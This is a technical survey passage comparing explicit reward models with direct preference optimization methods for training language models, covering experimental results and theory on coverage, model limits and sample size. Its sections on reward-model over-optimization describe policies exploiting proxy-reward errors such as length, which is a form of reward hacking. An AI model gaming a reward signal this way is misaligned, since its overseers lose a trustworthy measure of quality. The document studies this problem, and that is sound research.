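Two experiments with iterative DPO varied only the reward used to choose pairs of the policy's new responses for further training. The reward came from either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of a DPO policy. Lin and colleagues measured length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for a 2-billion-parameter model, and Zhang and colleagues measured average win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

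| Training | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 10.1 | 63.3 |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward as judge | 11.1 | 66.8 |
| Iterative DPO, explicit reward model as judge | 13.9 | 72.7 |

This comes close to training a policy on its own new responses without a separate reward model, which Swamy and colleagues did not test in their summarization experiment. Training this way produced about 30% to 40% of the full improvement, and switching to the explicit reward model produced the rest. These shares are rough, partly because Zhang and colleagues' iterative runs divided the prompts among three rounds. But in both experiments, new responses helped by themselves, and the explicit model added further improvement.

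Zhang and colleagues' distillation method, DP3O, passes the explicit model's judgement to the policy without new responses. If the explicit model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\hat p$, the policy trains towards the target

$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

instead of towards 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target is 0.8, so training stops widening the gap in implicit reward once it reaches $\ln 4$. Plain DPO would widen it without limit.

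Softer targets alone don't explain DP3O's benefit. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount averaged 54.7% and 58.3%, both below plain DPO. DP3O did worse when an implicit reward supplied the probabilities. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons, iterative DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%.

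The gains were smaller on larger models. DP3O's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 17.6 for Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1 for DPO, and 19.3 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2. Without the length adjustment, DP3O scored slightly lower than DPO on Llama, at 15.3 compared with 15.5. The DPO scores came from another research group's runs, so small differences mean little.

*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores differently. It multiplies the policy's probability for each of a few candidate responses by the exponential of that response's scaled reward, then trains the policy to match the result. In a first test with a 410-million-parameter model, the policy ranked 56% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO, both close to chance.

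### Over-optimizing an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model that judges well on average can still make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

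The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets the early rate of improvement, and $b$ determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. For best-of-N sampling, the score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

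Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result could depend on their settings, but it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO kept most of its lead without the penalty.

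Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average, so optimizing harder still helps. Something else must go wrong for the true score to fall. For example, the proxy may be very inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, or it may reward a feature such as length that was only correlated with quality in the training data.

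More data postpones the problem slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

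The bound applies to any policy learned from the comparisons, with or without a reward model. However, the proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are unrelated, so it does not cover generalization from one response to another, which is where explicit and implicit rewards differ.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of regularization. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

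Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. With weak regularization, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once. IPO, which sets a target for the gap in implicit reward, was the least affected, and at the largest model size it showed little or no decline.

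The cause must be partly different, because an offline direct method never searches for responses that a reward model overrates. Its probability can drift to responses that the comparisons don't cover, as it could with response C in the three-response example. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small artificial task where a network chooses one of three actions at each step. They first taught the network to imitate one sequence, then trained it on a single comparison in which that sequence was preferred to another. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the comparison became less probable.

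Length was one feature the summarization policies exploited. The implicit reward tracked length most closely in the smallest models and in those kept closest to the reference policy. Correcting for length changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimization.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 2%, and training lowers the preferred response to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses.

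Some decline is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which is never positive. A policy that moves away from the reference in any direction, good or bad, will on average make the preferred responses less likely. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates improved as this happened, up to a point, and then declined.

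DPO can do harm when it moves probability to the wrong responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), training Llama 3 8B with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar vectors inside the network. For these pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. Removing such pairs from the training data largely prevented the harm.

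### Does an accurate reward model train a better policy?

For direct methods, the implicit reward's accuracy poorly predicts the policy's quality. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the two for DPO and SLiC, and the relation they found for IPO disappeared when they compared models of the same size. Tang and colleagues had found much the same in their offline runs.

Accuracy can mislead for explicit reward models too. Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the policy's responses may differ too much from the benchmark's for a benchmark score to be informative. A reward model also provides little guidance if it gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues found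 that explicit models consistently produced wider gaps between scores than implicit ones, which should help PPO.

How well a benchmark predicts results depends on what the reward model is used for. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models and found that its scores strongly predicted their performance in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, so a reward model that scores well may not suit a given policy.

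Two papers report weak correlations between reward model accuracy and training results, but neither is conclusive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its new benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and if so, chance could easily produce them. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained. On one benchmark, though, all of them scored between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to reveal much about the correlation. On the same benchmark, a score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

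The judges in Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiments differ much more in accuracy. They treated another language model's preferences as the correct labels and trained a policy with each of three judges. A prompted language model agreed with the labels on 52% of pairs, a language model fine-tuned to judge on 68%, and an explicit reward model on 82%. The resulting policies beat the reference policy 70%, 75% and 77% of the time, respectively. More accurate judges produced better policies, but a 30-point increase in accuracy raised the win rate by only 7 points, and even the prompted model, which was barely better than chance, produced a large improvement over the reference policy.

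## What theory predicts about coverage, model limits and sample size

Proofs let theorists study one factor at a time, whereas experiments usually change several at once. Theorists can assume, for example, that both methods have unlimited comparisons, or that only one can use fresh samples. They have found conditions under which a two-stage method should do better and others under which a direct method should. These conditions are simpler than those in any real system, and they fit robots less well than language models.

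### What the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure coverage by comparing how often a trained policy produces a given response with how often the reference policy does. They assume the reference policy also produced the responses people compared. If the trained policy produces a response 100 times as often as the reference policy, an error in that response's score matters 100 times as much after training as it did in the data.

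Global coverage means that one constant limits this ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi.$$

Local coverage requires a limit $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\kappa$. Suppose a method has learned a reward, explicit or implicit, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO then falls short of the best penalized reward by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The bound for the two-stage method is of order $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

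The two-stage method needs only local coverage because its policy can't move far from the reference policy. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy for those scores has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference. Developers often clip or normalize rewards, so such a bound is realistic. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound, and its loss has no term for responses outside the data.

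Song and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, A, B and C, of which the reference policy produces only A and B. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' counterexample, the implicit reward is nearly correct on the data. Take $\beta=1$ and suppose the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B. The difference between their rewards is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But both probabilities are about 0.905 times what they should be, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because that policy never produces C.

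A language model gives every response some probability, which makes its $C_{\text{glo}}$ finite but far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses of 53 tokens. The least likely must have a probability below $10^{-249}$, so a policy that always wrote it would have a ratio above $10^{249}$. The two-stage ratio can also be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as probable. These bounds describe each method's worst case, which may be far from what training usually produces.

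*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even an unlimited dataset constrains DPO only on responses that the data-collecting policy could write, so collecting more comparisons from that policy doesn't remove the problem.

### Better coverage guarantees without a reward model

Song and colleagues' proof relies on keeping the policy near the reference, which a direct method can also do. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from new responses sampled from the policy. It needs no labels for these responses and no reward model. On summaries of forum posts, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered its KL divergence from 45 to 27. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49.

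The gain for the smaller model is uncertain, since scores varied by about 2.5 points between its three runs. HyPO still scored below published PPO results. The penalty probably accounts for only part of PPO's advantage, because Xu and colleagues' PPO kept most of its lead without it.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) offers another remedy, which needs no fresh responses. It adds a supervised term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for giving the preferred responses a high probability. This term is similar to the bias regularizer in DPPO and CPL, which also favours recorded behaviour. The paper analyses the method under partial coverage, where the data have to cover a good target policy but not every policy.

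Coverage matters for other direct losses too. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse a broad class of them in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-Based RL*, without relying on DPO's change of variables. They find that the policy's quality depends partly on coverage, the choice of loss and whether a normalizing baseline is used. A small summarization study supports some of their findings.

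Coverage ratios treat every response separately, but a network generalizes from one to another. Song and colleagues give an example with two features: A has only the first, C has only the second, and B has half of each. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose people compare only B with C and prefer B. DPO can fit this preference by raising the weight on the first feature and lowering the weight on the second, which raises A's score the most. If each weight moves by 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. B has become less likely even though people preferred it to C, which is the right outcome if A is the best of the three.

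### When one of the models is too limited

The same two features can also trap a direct method. Suppose that A and C are equally good, with a reward of 1, and B has a reward of 0. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses this arrangement to study models that can't represent the truth, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. It judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. These are the results for each case:

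| What can represent the truth | Result |
|---|---|
| Both the reward model and the policy | The methods tie |
| Only the reward model | The two-stage method is never worse, and sometimes better |
| Only the policy | DPO is never worse, and sometimes better |
| Neither, and both have the same limits | The two-stage method and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one is more flexible than the other | Either method can win |

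The tie in the first row is the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved. To see how the next two cases arise, suppose the policy can use only the two features. Its probabilities for A, B and C are then proportional to

$$e^{u},\quad 1,\quad e^{-u}$$

for some number $u$. Such a policy can make B rare only by strongly favouring A over C, or C over A.

DPO won't do either. People choose between A and C at random, so any difference between the implicit rewards of A and C raises the loss. The preference for A over B pushes $u$ up and the preference for C over B pushes it down by the same amount, so training ends at $u=0$, where a third of the policy's responses are still B.

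A two-stage method with the correct reward model searches for the policy with the highest value, and favouring one of two equally good responses does not lower a policy's value. With $\beta=0.1$, the best choice is either $u=10$ or $u=-10$. The table shows $u=10$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the limited policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two-stage method with the limited policy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
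| Best policy of any kind | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Now suppose that the reward model has to use the two features and the policy can be anything. The same conflicting comparisons lead the reward model to give all three responses the same score. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged, with a value of 0.67. DPO finds the best policy, which has a value of 0.96.

Fresh labels don't necessarily improve a limited policy. The researchers calculated the training path of online DPO for rewards of 12, 0 and 12, with $\beta=1$ and $u$ restricted to between −2 and 2. They used a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO close to the two-stage objective, but it ended at the same policy as offline DPO. That policy had a value of 8.0, while the best available policy had a value of 9.9. Each new comparison of A with C still pushed the policy to treat them equally.

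Fresh labels can help when the reward model and policy have the same limits. In an example with rewards of 24 for A, 0 for B and 12 for C, no setting of the two features fits all three reward gaps. Online DPO gives more weight to the pairs its current policy is likely to generate, and here it finds a better policy than either offline DPO or the two-stage method.

The examples for the last row of the table prove only that each outcome is possible. In one, the two-stage method wins by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, the more flexible reward model overestimates the rewards, and the two-stage method optimizes too far for those estimates and loses by about 0.000005 in value.

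The paper argues that, for language models, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part. The policy has the harder task, as in Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

### A test with GPT-2

The researchers tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer.

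The two-stage method did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward was correct. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. In the first comparison, both methods learned from the true reward on their own fresh responses. They differed mainly in the loss, because the two-stage method used a squared-error loss on reward differences instead of PPO. This makes it a fairly clean test of the two objectives, but it didn't involve learning a reward model from preference data.

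The tests with a limited reward model compared the two methods less fairly. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for every new pair, while the two-stage method relied on a poor reward model fitted to a fixed dataset. DPO's advantage in these tests came partly from better labels. In most real projects, the labeller's errors would affect DPO too.

### How many comparisons each method needs

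The paper's other main result concerns limited data, when both the reward model and the policy can represent the truth. In its example, each response has two tokens. The first token's own reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A policy must also consider how the first token affects the reward available from the second, and the paper constructs the example so that this extra value depends on all $d$ features. The reward model therefore has only $k$ important weights to learn for the first token, while the policy may have $d$.

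To exploit this, they fit the reward model with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight and so pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. They measure error by taking the true and predicted reward gaps for each training pair, squaring the difference and averaging over the pairs. With $n$ comparisons, the error is

$$\text{at most of order }\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\text{ for reward learning},\qquad\text{at least of order }\frac{d}{n}\text{ for DPO}.$$

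The limit for DPO applies to the worst case. The table gives these rates for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, ignoring unknown constants. The last column shows a faster rate for sparse preference learning, taken from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025).

| Comparisons | DPO, $d/n$ | Reward learning with an $\ell_1$ penalty | Best sparse rate, $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
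| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.023 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.0032 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.00046 |

The two middle columns switch order at about 14,500 comparisons. Because the square-root rate is only an upper limit on reward learning's error and $d/n$ is only a lower limit on DPO's, the switch doesn't mean that DPO wins with more data. Ordinary reward learning, with no penalty, also has an upper limit of order $d/n$. The best sparse rate is about 22 times smaller than $d/n$ at every sample size. To reach it, an estimator must use at most $k$ nonzero weights, and a direct search for the right ten features out of 1,000 would have to try about $2.6\times10^{23}$ combinations.

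The theorem is also a limited argument for reward models. The proven advantage comes from the $\ell_1$ penalty, which developers don't normally use when they train reward models. A direct method could benefit from the same penalty. In the theorem's construction, the part of the policy's weights that depends on all $d$ features can be worked out from the features of the second token. A direct method could subtract that part and penalize only the rest, which would give it the same fitting problem and error rate as the reward model. The lower limit for DPO assumes that part is unknown.

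Other conditions make the example easier to analyse but less realistic. Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token, and every response in the training data consists of the same token twice. A small error on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. The paper's limit on how far the two-stage policy falls short shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$. Ignoring constants again, this limit is smaller than the corresponding one for DPO only up to about 2,400 comparisons.

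The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons. As the data shrank, explicit reward learning pulled ahead of DPO's implicit reward on labels of both overall quality and safety. This agrees with the theorem, but the explicit model had no sparsity penalty, so the theorem can't fully explain the result. Both kinds of model also used the same lightly tuned learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

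### Counting parameters

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make a more general comparison. Their reward model is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and their policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They measure how much true reward each method loses. Apart from the loss caused by the KL penalty itself, the rates are

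$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\text{ for the two-stage method},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\text{ for DPO}.$$

A fixed $\beta$ keeps DPO's policy near the reference however much data there is, so $\beta$ has to shrink as $n$ grows. The best choice is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's rate $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ and removes its apparent advantage in how fast the error falls with $n$. Which method has the lower rate then depends on whether the reward model or the policy has more parameters. With 100 reward parameters, 10,000 policy parameters and a million comparisons, the rate is 0.01 for learning a reward model first and 0.1 for DPO.

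In language work the reward model and the policy are often about the same size, and the bounds then favour neither method. An exception is the work of Ouyang and colleagues, whose reward model was far smaller than their largest policy. Nika and colleagues also argue that the two-stage method does better when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual for language models, but their bounds offer little support for this. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and the DPO bound holds only when the sample size $n$ is large enough.

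Their result for limited reward models agrees with the earlier example. If the best available reward model is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ on some response, the two-stage bound includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that more data can't remove. DPO's extra error can shrink as $\beta$ does, if the policy can represent the best solution.

### Which assumptions hold for robots

Most of these theorems treat a response as a single choice from a known starting point. This suits text, where both responses answer the same prompt and adding a token always has the same effect. Nika and colleagues extend their analysis to tasks with many steps, but only if the effects of actions are fully predictable and both trajectories start in the same state. Their version of DPO also uses how often a policy visits each state, which a robot can't calculate without knowing how its surroundings change.

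An explicit reward model can more easily handle comparisons between segments that start in different states. If people judge segments by total reward, the model can score each step and add up the scores, wherever the segments begin. DPO needs the segments to start in the same state, and CPL avoids this requirement only by assuming that people judge segments by regret.

Random outcomes are harder for a direct method to handle. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup slowly, for a reward of 1, or quickly. A quick grasp works 70% of the time, earning 3, and otherwise breaks the cup, earning −9. Its average reward is −0.6, so the slow grasp is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer a successful quick grasp to a slow one 88% of the time and almost never prefer a failed one, so the quick grasp wins about 62% of comparisons.

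DPO on whole trajectories gives the successful and failed quick grasps the same implicit reward, because the robot took the same actions in both. It therefore learns to favour the quick grasp. An accurate reward model gives the two outcomes different scores, and reinforcement learning can average over them. No policy can control whether the cup breaks, so even a policy with a very large network is too limited in the same sense as in the earlier examples. Labels based on regret would avoid this mistake, because they would penalise the quick grasp even when it happened to work.

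Coverage also gets harder over many steps. If two policies start in the same state, the unknown dynamics cancel from the coverage ratio, which becomes the product of the probability ratios for each action. If training makes each of 64 actions 1.2 times as probable, the whole segment becomes about 117,000 times as probable. A KL penalty on newly generated behaviour could limit this, but the robot would have to move to generate it, even with a method like HyPO that needs no new labels.

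*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an offline method can compete with any target policy the data cover. Song and colleagues note that this method takes too much computation to use at scale. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) instead learn a model of the environment from recorded behaviour and ask for preferences between simulated attempts. Their method treats situations outside the data cautiously, and its guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

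Nika and colleagues' result for many-step tasks also assumes that the second stage finds the exact best policy for the learned reward. With text, more computation can bring a system closer to that policy. A robot may also need more experience of how its body and surroundings behave. On the robot-hand data, implicit Q-learning trained with the true reward still fell well short of DPPO.
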